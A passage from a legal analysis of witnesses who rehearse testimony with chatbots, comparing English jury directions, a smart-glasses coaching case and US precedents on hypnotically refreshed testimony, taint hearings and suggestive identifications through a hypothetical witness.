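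English courts rarely allow experts to explain memory to the jury, because they regard ordinary memory as something jurors already understand from their own lives. They rely on judges' directions instead. The best-known is the *Turnbull* direction, which warns jurors that a convincing witness may have identified the wrong person. It was not designed for a case like *FGD*, where the complainant and defendant already knew each other.

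Helm tested whether directions work in an online experiment with 411 British adults. They read a short account of a murder trial, based loosely on the case of Sam Hallam, whose conviction the Court of Appeal quashed in 2012. In the strong version, two witnesses independently linked the defendant to the attack straight away. In the weak version, neither named him at first. The first witness identified him after seeing him in the street the next day, and the second did so after hearing his name from the first witness. Eight memory experts read the weak version, and all would have acquitted.

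Before reading the evidence, some participants received a basic direction that an honest and convincing witness can be wrong. Others received a longer "training" direction, which described research on false memories and explained how they form. The rest received neither. The table compares the training direction with no direction.

| Response | No direction | Training direction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that testimony often reflects later information | 67.8% | 78.0% |
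| Agreed that confidence can be affected by things unrelated to accuracy | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| Guilty verdicts, weak evidence | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| Guilty verdicts, strong evidence | 72.1% | 73.3% |

The training direction cut convictions on the weak evidence by nearly half but barely changed them on the strong evidence. The basic direction did not significantly change verdicts or beliefs about memory, although it made people think the defendant was somewhat less likely to be responsible.

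This is encouraging for the Court of Appeal's approach, with some reservations. The result for the first statement in the table just missed statistical significance, as did the test of whether the training direction affected the two versions of the case differently (p = 0.096). The evidence that the direction made people more discerning, rather than generally more sceptical, is therefore tentative. Almost a quarter of those who received it still convicted on evidence that no expert thought sufficient. The participants also read a summary alone and did not hear witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors.

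The experiment also did not test the hardest part of the defence's argument, because its participants only had to notice that a witness might have been influenced, not work out which of 24 answers had changed. The Court of Appeal's confidence in juries rests largely on judges' experience, but judges can learn little about this from experience because jurors do not give reasons for their verdicts.

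Helm's findings do suggest how to improve a direction. Jurors need to know why a sincere witness can be wrong, preferably with an example, and to hear this before the evidence. A judge can't do that if the documents emerge halfway through a trial, as they did in *FGD*, but can at a retrial. The following wording is constructed and would need adapting to the case:

> Before this trial, the witness read answers suggested by a computer program. The program did not see what happened. People can read or hear about a detail and later honestly remember seeing it. In one experiment, people watched a film and were then asked a question that mentioned a barn. The film showed no barn, but a week later some of them said they had seen one. A witness can therefore be honest and confident but mistaken. As you listen, compare the witness's answers with the recorded interview and with the program's suggestions.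 If an important point first appears after the witness used the program, consider whether other evidence supports it.

The comparison lets jurors apply the warning. They won't identify every borrowed answer, but they can focus on the answers most likely to have changed.

### The witness in smart glasses

A civil judge took a much harder line in *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), a High Court dispute over who owned a property company. One of the claimants, Laimonas Jakstys, gave evidence through an interpreter in January. He kept pausing before he answered, and both the opposing barrister and the interpreter heard interference coming from around him. He turned out to be wearing smart glasses, and the judge told him to take them off. A few questions later, a voice came from the phone in his jacket.

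Jakstys denied that he had been receiving answers and said he thought ChatGPT had caused the voice. His call log showed several calls that day to a contact saved as "abra kadabra", the last of them three minutes before he was due to testify. He said the contact was a taxi driver, and later reported his phones stolen. The judge did not believe his explanations and found that someone had been coaching him during cross-examination, but did not decide who.

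The judge rejected Jakstys's evidence "in its entirety", and the live coaching was only one of her reasons. He had also lied to her about the smart glasses, his written statements were clearly the work of other people, and he had failed to search his emails for documents he had to disclose. Some summaries make the rejection sound like an automatic consequence of the glasses. Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026), for example, mentions only the live coaching.

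The complainant in *FGD* was in a very different position from Jakstys. They had prepared before the trial and, when asked about the documents, said that they had used AI. They also had a recorded interview from years earlier. In Jakstys's case, the judge did not accept even his written statements as his own evidence, and the court had no record of what the voice told him. Neither of the Court of Appeal's reasons for letting a jury hear the complainant would have helped him.

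The type of trial also mattered, because a civil judge sitting without a jury can hear all the evidence, give one witness's testimony no weight and decide the case on the rest. Ten people had testified about the facts of the Oneta dispute, so rejecting one person's testimony did not end the trial.

Civil judges can also give evidence less weight without rejecting it. The law firm Reed Smith describes a case in which the court could not be sure that witness statements were in the witnesses' own words and received no satisfactory explanation. The court treated the evidence cautiously. Jurors in a criminal trial can do the same if they know how the witness prepared.

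### The retrial and later decisions

The Court of Appeal ordered the Crown Court to list *FGD* within two weeks and to hold the retrial as early as possible, because the allegations were old. The defendant remained on unconditional bail. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report that the retrial had taken place and no later decision applying the ruling.

The retrial may have happened despite the lack of reports. The initials FGD are random, and the court left identifying details out of its judgment so that it could publish without waiting for a retrial, so a newspaper report of the new trial might be hard to connect with the appeal.

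The Court of Appeal considered AI again in September in *R v Gibson*, the case in which a police officer wrote a victim statement with Copilot. Dolan and Hill report that the officer is no longer on frontline duties and is under investigation. But *Gibson* was an appeal against sentence after a guilty plea, so no jury had to assess a coached witness. The Court of Appeal has yet to rule on a witness who used a chatbot before anyone recorded their account.

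## Admissibility tests from hypnosis and child-interview cases

Long before chatbots existed, US judges had to deal with witnesses whose memories someone else might have altered. In the leading cases, the suggestion came from a hypnotist, a child-abuse investigator or the circumstances in which a witness identified a suspect, so applying those decisions to chatbots requires inference. The decisions differ on whether jurors should hear such a witness, who must prove that the memory is reliable, and whether it matters where the suggestion came from.

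### A month of practice

Nora, a hypothetical witness, sees a man push a pensioner over outside a pharmacy, take his bag and jump into a waiting car. An hour later she describes the push, the bag and "a silver car" to a police officer whose body camera is recording. She says of the driver, "I didn't really see him."

Five months later, Nora expects to testify against the man who took the bag, and she practises with a chatbot every evening for 30 days. On the fourth evening, she answers an open question by typing that the car's passenger door had a dent in it. On the ninth, the chatbot asks, "Was the driver's beard full or trimmed?" She guesses "full". The chatbot praises the detail, and they rehearse it for three weeks.

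Police then arrest a second man as the driver. His silver car has a dented passenger door. The police, who know nothing about the chatbot, show Nora a set of photographs. She picks out the second man, who has a full beard, and says she is certain. She has saved her whole conversation with the chatbot.

### The ordinary rules

Under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied, witnesses may testify about something only if a jury could find that they have personal knowledge of it. Their own testimony can be enough to show this. Nora was there and saw the car, so she can testify about it. Her testimony about the driver's beard is more doubtful, given what she told the officer, but a judge would probably let the jury decide because she now says she saw it. The test is whether she could have seen the driver, even if her memory of him has since changed.

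Rule 612 covers documents that witnesses use to refresh their memories. If a witness uses one while testifying, the other side can inspect it, ask about it and put the relevant parts in evidence. If the witness used it beforehand, the judge can allow the same if justice requires it. The defence would have a good argument for seeing the conversation if Nora reread it the night before the trial, and a weaker one if she had not opened it for weeks. Either way, Rule 612 would help the defence question her but would not keep her testimony from the jury.

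In the United States, unlike in England, practising answers is not improper in itself. The American Bar Association accepted in Formal Opinion 508 (2023) that lawyers may discuss a witness's expected testimony, go through likely cross-examination and suggest clearer wording. They may not encourage or help a witness to testify falsely, or signal answers during testimony. A US judge would therefore be less likely than the trial judge in *R v FGD* to treat Nora's practice as a breach of the rules, and more likely to ask whether it had made her evidence unreliable.

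### Excluding a witness after hypnosis

For decades, American courts refused to admit testimony that depended on hypnosis. In 1968 a Maryland court let jurors hear a witness who had been hypnotised and decide whether to believe her, and courts in several other states followed. Other judges soon began to doubt that jurors could make that decision.

The most influential of the stricter decisions came from a California rape case. The complainant had been drinking on the night of the alleged rape, and her memory had gaps. More than three months later, on the evening before the trial was due to start, a deputy district attorney hypnotised her at the courthouse while the trial prosecutor watched. Before the hypnosis, she had said she woke up naked, tied and gagged in her bedroom. At trial she said she had woken up fully clothed on the couch, and she attributed the change to hypnosis.

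In *People v. Shirley*, the California Supreme Court held that a witness who had been hypnotized should not have testified (Mosk, 1982). The court applied the *Frye* test, which admits evidence from a scientific technique only if scientists in the field generally accept the technique as reliable. Scientists did not generally accept hypnosis as a way of restoring memory. A person under hypnosis is very open to suggestion, wants to please the hypnotist and fills gaps with invented material. Afterwards neither the witness nor an expert can separate the inventions from real memories. The witness also grows more confident with each retelling, which makes cross-examination less effective.

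The court barred hypnotised witnesses from testifying about the events, including things they had described clearly before hypnosis. It made exceptions for unrelated subjects and for defendants testifying in their own trials. If a court treated chatbot practice the same way, Nora could not tell the jury about the push, although a camera recorded her describing it an hour after it happened.

California later relaxed the rule. In *People v. Hayes* (1989), the California Supreme Court held that a witness could still testify about events they had recalled and related before hypnosis. The state's Evidence Code also came to set conditions for admitting such testimony. In *People v. Burroughs*, Vartabedian (1987) applied those conditions to a kidnapping victim whom a police officer had hypnotised.

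A similar rule for chatbots would let Nora describe the push, the bag and the silver car. It would exclude the beard, but also the dent, because she first mentioned it after she had started practising. The jury would lose a detail that came from Nora and matches the car.

### Safeguards in New Jersey

New Jersey at first tried to separate reliable from unreliable hypnosis. The case involved Jane Sell, who was stabbed in her bedroom in 1978 and could not or would not say who did it. Three weeks later a psychiatrist hypnotised her with two officers from the prosecutor's office present. One of them asked whether the attacker was David, her husband, and she said no. The officer then asked, "Is it Paul?", meaning her former husband, Paul Hurd, and she said yes. After the trance she doubted her answer, but the detective and the psychiatrist encouraged her to accept it.

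In *State v. Hurd* (1981), Justice Pashman wrote for the New Jersey Supreme Court that a hypnotised witness could testify if the procedure was reasonably likely to produce recall as accurate as ordinary memory. The court did not require greater accuracy because ordinary witnesses also fill gaps in their memories and absorb suggestions. The side calling the witness had to prove reliability by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". It also had to show that the session met six conditions, which the table applies to Nora.

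| Condition in *Hurd* | Nora's practice |
|---|---|
| An experienced psychiatrist or psychologist runs the session | Not met |
| That person is independent of both sides and the investigators | Met, since the chatbot worked for neither side |
| A record exists of anything the police or lawyers told the hypnotist | Met, since they told the chatbot nothing |
| The hypnotist first takes a detailed account without adding to it | Partly met by the short police recording |
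| A record exists of all contact between hypnotist and witness | Met if the saved conversation is complete |
| Nobody else is present | Met |

Nora's practice satisfies most of the conditions even though the chatbot suggested the beard. The conditions mainly help a judge see what happened, and the judge must still decide whether the testimony is reliable. In *Hurd*, the court said it might have overlooked the missing formalities if they had been the only problem. It excluded the identification because of the detective's questions and the pressure on Sell, and because no other evidence supported it. The chatbot's question about the beard is open to the same objection as "Is it Paul?"

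New Jersey abandoned safeguards because of a later case. In 1986 a man sexually assaulted a woman in her dark bedroom. Before hypnosis, she said she had seen his face only once and could make out shapes but "nothing in detail". While she was under hypnosis, the psychologist told her that she would remember the face "crystal clear". At trial she had no doubt that the man was Clarence Moore. A lawyer reminded her that she had earlier said she could not see clearly beyond a few feet without her contact lenses. She replied that "before I was hypnotized that was accurate".

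In *State v. Moore* (2006), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court made hypnotically refreshed testimony generally inadmissible. One important reason was that Martin Orne, the researcher who had proposed the safeguards, no longer thought they were enough. They could make a session less suggestive, but they couldn't stop a witness from mixing distorted memories with real ones or trusting the distorted ones too much. By the court's count, 26 states excluded such testimony in some form, nine judged each case on all its circumstances, six required safeguards and four left the matter to the jury.

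### When the defendant is the witness

A defendant's constitutional right to testify limits a state's power to exclude altered memories. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987) concerned Vickie Rock, who was tried for shooting her husband during a fight. She could not remember the details until a neuropsychologist hypnotised her. She then recalled that her finger had not been on the trigger and that the gun had gone off when her husband grabbed her arm. An expert who examined the gun found that it could fire when hit, without anyone pulling the trigger.

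The trial judge let Rock repeat only the pre-hypnosis memories recorded in the neuropsychologist's notes. The notes were sketchy, and the prosecutor objected whenever she went beyond them. The judge agreed that 99% of the testimony she wanted to give about the fight was inadmissible.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Arkansas could not automatically exclude everything a defendant remembered after hypnosis. A state could set guidelines or show that particular testimony was too unreliable to admit. The majority pointed to other ways of testing such evidence, including recordings, independent evidence, cross-examination, experts and jury instructions. The dissenters thought the Constitution did not require state courts to make their own scientific assessment in every case.

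If the alleged driver had practised with a chatbot for a month, a court would struggle to justify automatically banning his testimony. Nora cannot rely on *Rock*, because the court expressed no opinion about witnesses other than defendants. A dissenting opinion in *Moore* called this imbalance unfair to victims. The majority answered that defendants deserve the greatest protection because their liberty is at stake.

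The notes in *Rock* also show a weakness in any rule that admits only what a witness said before the suggestion. The officer asked Nora few questions, so she may have remembered many things that day that aren't on the recording.

### Suggestive interviews and the taint hearing

In 1988 a New Jersey jury convicted the nursery-school teacher Margaret Kelly Michaels on 115 counts, most of them for sexual offences against children. The judge sentenced her to 47 years in prison. An appeal court reversed the convictions, and the state's Supreme Court then had to decide how to handle the children's evidence if prosecutors retried her.

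In *State v. Michaels*, Handler (1994) described interviews that broke almost every rule of good questioning. The court had transcripts for 34 children, and investigators had asked all but five of them questions suggesting that sexual acts had occurred. Investigators told 17 children that others had already said Michaels did bad things, and told 15 that she was in jail for doing them. They encouraged children who accused her, showed disapproval when children denied abuse, and gave mock police badges to those who cooperated. They did not record half of the earliest interviews.

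The court required a taint hearing, a pre-trial hearing on whether suggestive questioning has made a witness's evidence too unreliable to admit. The defendant must first produce "some evidence" that suggestive or coercive interviews led to the statements. The prosecution must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the statements or testimony are reliable enough to admit anyway. It can call experts or offer independent evidence. If the judge admits any of the evidence, jurors decide how much weight to give it without hearing the judge's conclusions.

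This test would suit Nora's case better than the hypnosis rules, because a judge can admit part of a witness's evidence. The defence could easily use the saved conversation to show "some evidence" of suggestion. The prosecution could answer with the body-camera recording for the push, the bag and the silver car. For the dent, it could show that Nora typed it first and that the defendant's car has one. It would have very little support for the beard. The defendant has one, but so do plenty of men, and Nora had said that she didn't really see the driver.

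Whether *Michaels* should apply to adults is disputable. The court relied on broad agreement about how to interview young children, although it did not decide whether children in general are more suggestible than adults. The interviewers in that case also worked for the state, whereas Nora chose to use a chatbot. Some critics objected to the hearing even for children. *Child Witness and Presumption Authenticity After State v. Michaels* called it a new barrier to evidence, and the article *People v. Michael M* criticised a New York court for relying on *Michaels* and argued that a criminal trial already has ways to test a child's truthfulness. That argument is stronger for adults, who can usually explain under cross-examination how they used a chatbot, but weaker if the witness sincerely misremembers where a detail came from.

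The *Michaels* court based its approach partly on cases about adults, including *Hurd*. An appeal court later cited *Michaels* in *State of New Jersey v. Cecilia X. Chen* (2008), which concerned an adult's identification of her attacker. A hearing does not automatically lead to exclusion. In a case described in a 2023 New Jersey decision, a defendant relied on *Michaels* to challenge a six-year-old's recorded interview. The trial judge heard testimony and refused to exclude the interview.

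### Identifications and private suggestion

Nora's choice of photograph falls under the law on identification evidence, where whether there is a hearing can depend on the source of the suggestion. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), a woman told police that she had seen a man breaking into a car. When an officer asked for a more specific description, she pointed out of her kitchen window and said it was the man standing next to another officer in the car park. The setting was suggestive, but the police had not arranged it to get an identification. A month later she could not pick him out of a set of photographs.

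The Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a judge to screen an identification for reliability only when police arranged unnecessarily suggestive circumstances. Screening is meant partly to deter police from arranging them, and that reason does not apply when police did nothing wrong. The court also noted that most identifications involve some suggestion, so a broader rule would require judges to screen nearly all of them. When police did not arrange the circumstances, the court relied instead on defence lawyers, cross-examination, jury instructions and the ordinary rules of evidence. Those rules often let a judge exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

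If the police showed Nora the photographs fairly, *Perry* gives the defendant no constitutional right to a reliability hearing, because the suggestion came from a chatbot that she chose to use. The same will be true of most private chatbot use. The defendant might have that right if a detective had told Nora to practise with the chatbot or had given it a description of the suspect.

States can go further. In *State v. Henderson*, the New Jersey Supreme Court (2011) revised its test for identification evidence. A defendant who shows some evidence of suggestion can get a hearing, and the prosecution must then offer evidence that the identification is reliable. Unlike in *Michaels*, the defendant has the final burden of proving a very substantial likelihood of misidentification.

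On the same day, the New Jersey Supreme Court extended hearings to suggestion by private individuals in *New Jersey v. Chen*. The victim of an attack had identified her husband's former girlfriend as her attacker after he showed her pictures of the woman. Chief Justice Rabner cited research showing that private suggestion, like police suggestion, can make identifications less reliable and witnesses more confident. The court aimed to keep unreliable evidence from jurors, so it did not matter that the police had done nothing wrong. It required a hearing, on request, if there was evidence of "highly suggestive circumstances" that could lead to a mistaken identification.

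*Chen* is therefore a much better precedent for Nora's case than *Perry*. A single question about a beard might not count as highly suggestive, but three weeks of rehearsing the answer might. If the chatbot had found and shown her a news photograph of the defendant, her case would very closely resemble *Chen*.

### Experts on memory

An expert can explain to jurors why a sincere witness might be wrong. In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side calling the expert to show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. The rule has stated this standard of proof explicitly since December 2023.

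State courts have their own rules. In *People v. McDonald* (Mosk, 1984), the California Supreme Court held that a trial judge is usually wrong to exclude a psychologist's evidence about eyewitnesses if the case depends on an identification with little independent support and jurors may not understand the relevant psychology.

A psychologist in Nora's case could explain source confusion and the effect of praise, but could not reliably say that her memory of the beard was false. *Michaels* similarly allows experts to explain how interview techniques can mislead children, but not to give an opinion on whether a particular child is credible.

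### How far the comparison with hypnosis holds

In *Shirley*, Mosk cited Bartlett and Loftus at length and argued that hypnosis worsens the weaknesses of ordinary memory. Practice with a chatbot could do the same, leaving Nora, like the witness in *Moore*, very confident in a weak memory.

Hypnosis and chatbot conversations also differ in ways that should affect the legal rule. In these cases, hypnosis was a recognisable procedure for recovering memories, so a court could assess it as a whole. Chatbot conversations vary too much for that. Nora could have spent the month asking only where to park and who would question her, which would not have altered her account. An expert in *Moore* also testified that hypnosis appeared to increase false memories beyond the effect of leading questions alone. Chan's robbery-video experiment found no clear sign that a chat window has such an effect of its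 own, which is a reason to judge the suggestions in a conversation rather than the use of a chatbot.

People also expect different things from hypnosis and chatbots. In a 1999 survey that the New Jersey Supreme Court cited, 88% of respondents agreed to some extent that hypnosis helps people accurately remember things they otherwise could not. A witness who asks a chatbot for help with nerves may not expect to remember anything new.

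The *Frye* test may also not apply, since nobody would present Nora's practice as a scientific technique. Minnesota prosecutors made a related argument about hypnosis in 1980, saying that the test was meant for machines such as lie detectors. They lost, because the court thought hypnosis could change a witness's testimony so drastically that the same test should apply.

The transcript is the most useful difference. A hypnotist can suggest an answer through tone of voice or a pause, and even an expert watching a video may miss the cue. In a typed conversation, a lawyer can read every word the chatbot sent. Spoken chatbot conversations are closer to hypnosis because a written transcript leaves out the tone. But even a complete transcript cannot show whether Nora's memory changed. One of the experts in *Moore* made a similar criticism of relying on recordings of hypnosis.

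### Choosing between the options

The table compares four ways of dealing with a witness like Nora.

| Option | Likely errors | Cost | Who is most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all testimony about the event | Loses many true details | Low at trial, but some cases collapse | Complainants who are the only witness |
| Admit only what the witness said before using the chatbot | Loses true details that came later | Low if an early recording exists | Witnesses who gave a brief first account or none |
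| Hold a hearing on disputed details | Depends on the judge and the records | High, with possible experts and delay | Defendants who can't pay for an expert, and complainants who face a longer wait |
| Leave everything to the jury | Lets in false details | Low | Defendants facing a confident but mistaken witness |

Suppose 100 witnesses each practise with a chatbot that suggests one false detail, and 16 of them report it in court because of the chatbot. That matches the increase in Chan's experiment after a week, though the rate for real witnesses is unknown. Excluding all 100 witnesses would keep out the 16 false reports, but jurors would also lose all the accurate testimony those witnesses could give. Excluding only the details the chatbot introduced would keep out the same 16 reports and far less accurate testimony. Some true details would still be lost, because a chatbot's suggestions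 can be right.

Total exclusion can also end a prosecution. In *Moore*, the state conceded that it had no viable case without the post-hypnosis testimony. If courts extended that rule to chatbots, a rape complainant could lose the chance of a verdict because they had asked one for help with nerves. Other witnesses would have a strong reason to hide or delete their conversations, which would remove the best evidence of what the chatbot had suggested.

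Leaving everything to the jury avoids those problems, but it relies on cross-examination to expose a mistake that the witness sincerely believes. Judges can also warn jurors. New Jersey Courts' *Hypnotically Refreshed Testimony*, a model instruction, told jurors to consider the special features of testimony given after hypnosis and said they could accept all, part or none of it. The trial judge in *Moore* thought this instruction inadequate, partly because it did not address the witness's increased confidence.

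Hearings are the most precise option and the most expensive. In *Shirley*, the court predicted demands for documents, many expert witnesses and new grounds of appeal, and concluded that "the game is not worth the candle". A hearing about a typed conversation could be shorter than one about hypnosis, because the judge can often see who first mentioned a detail without an expert's help. A court could also limit the number of hearings by requiring the defence to identify an important detail that the chatbot introduced or confirmed, rather than just prove that the witness had used a chatbot.

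In Nora's case, the judge could admit her testimony about the push, the bag and the silver car without a hearing, since the police recorded it before she used the chatbot. For the dent, the judge would need only to check the chatbot conversation briefly. The hearing could then focus on the driver. If the judge excluded the beard, the judge should probably also exclude Nora's choice of photograph, because she may have picked the defendant because of the beard the chatbot had suggested.
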